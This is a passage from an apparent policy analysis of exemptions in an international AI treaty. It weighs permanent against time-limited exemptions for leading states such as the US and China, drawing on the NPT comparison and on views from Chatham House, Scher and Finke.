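The permanent exemption does slightly more harm than good, and the time-limited one is clearly worthwhile. Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the members never went beyond 20 per cent dilution, the permanent exemption would be 3.5 points ahead. A time limit helps only when the powerful state wants the exemption enough to keep earning it. If that state was certain to leave after five years, the time-limited version would be 1 point behind.

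The calculation measures benefit by the amount of computing power under inspection. Suppose instead that the state's closed sites have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe unless the state accepts the full terms. The risk over ten years is then 18 per cent with the permanent exemption and about 17 per cent with the time-limited one. The time limit puts much more computing power under inspection but barely reduces the risk of catastrophe, because the closed sites stay closed in four cases out of five.

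### With the leading powers or without them

Many people who want an AI agreement would accept unattractive terms to get the United States and China to join, and they have a strong case. Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without both countries. They also estimate that a halt covering only those two would last just a couple of years before another country caught up. Chatham House says that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training. If those positions hold, negotiators may have to either exempt both countries or accept that both will ignore the regime.

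The opposing view is that a regime that exempts the leading AI states is worse than one they don't join. Such a regime would hold back the countries that were behind and protect the leaders' advantage. It might also reassure the public without reducing the danger. A coalition without the leaders would at least not mislead the public about what it covered, and its members could tighten or abandon their rules as needed. It could even have some power over the leaders if it included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, though all three would be reluctant to use that power because they depend heavily on American protection or trade.

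Whether exemptions would erode an AI regime depends on what the regime is for. The NPT let five leading powers keep their arsenals, and it has still done a great deal to stop other states from getting the bomb. An AI agreement meant to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and smaller states could similarly work with exemptions for the United States and China, because both would want the rule to succeed, though the exemptions would cause some resentment. An agreement meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence could not work if either country's exemption covered large training runs, because those two states are the most likely to build it. Such an agreement would do very little to prevent superintelligence, and it may do harm if it persuades other governments that the problem is under control.

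An exemption limited to military sites falls between these cases. It would leave the main danger in place, but inspectors would gain experience in civil data centres, and engineers would have time to develop ways of checking military ones. Those benefits could justify accepting the exemption for a few years, with an expiry date that the exempted state could not block.

Governments might ask for fewer exemptions if they became more frightened. Finke assumes that states care less about protecting their sovereignty when they believe more strongly in the danger, and cites the inspections that governments accepted under the NPT as an example. Chatham House thinks lasting rules on AI may come only after a crisis. A government that truly believed one system could kill everybody would have little reason to want permission to build it, and would want to deny that permission to others. If a leading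 power asked for an exemption anyway, the other members would learn that it took the danger less seriously than they did, and some of them would begin to doubt the danger themselves.
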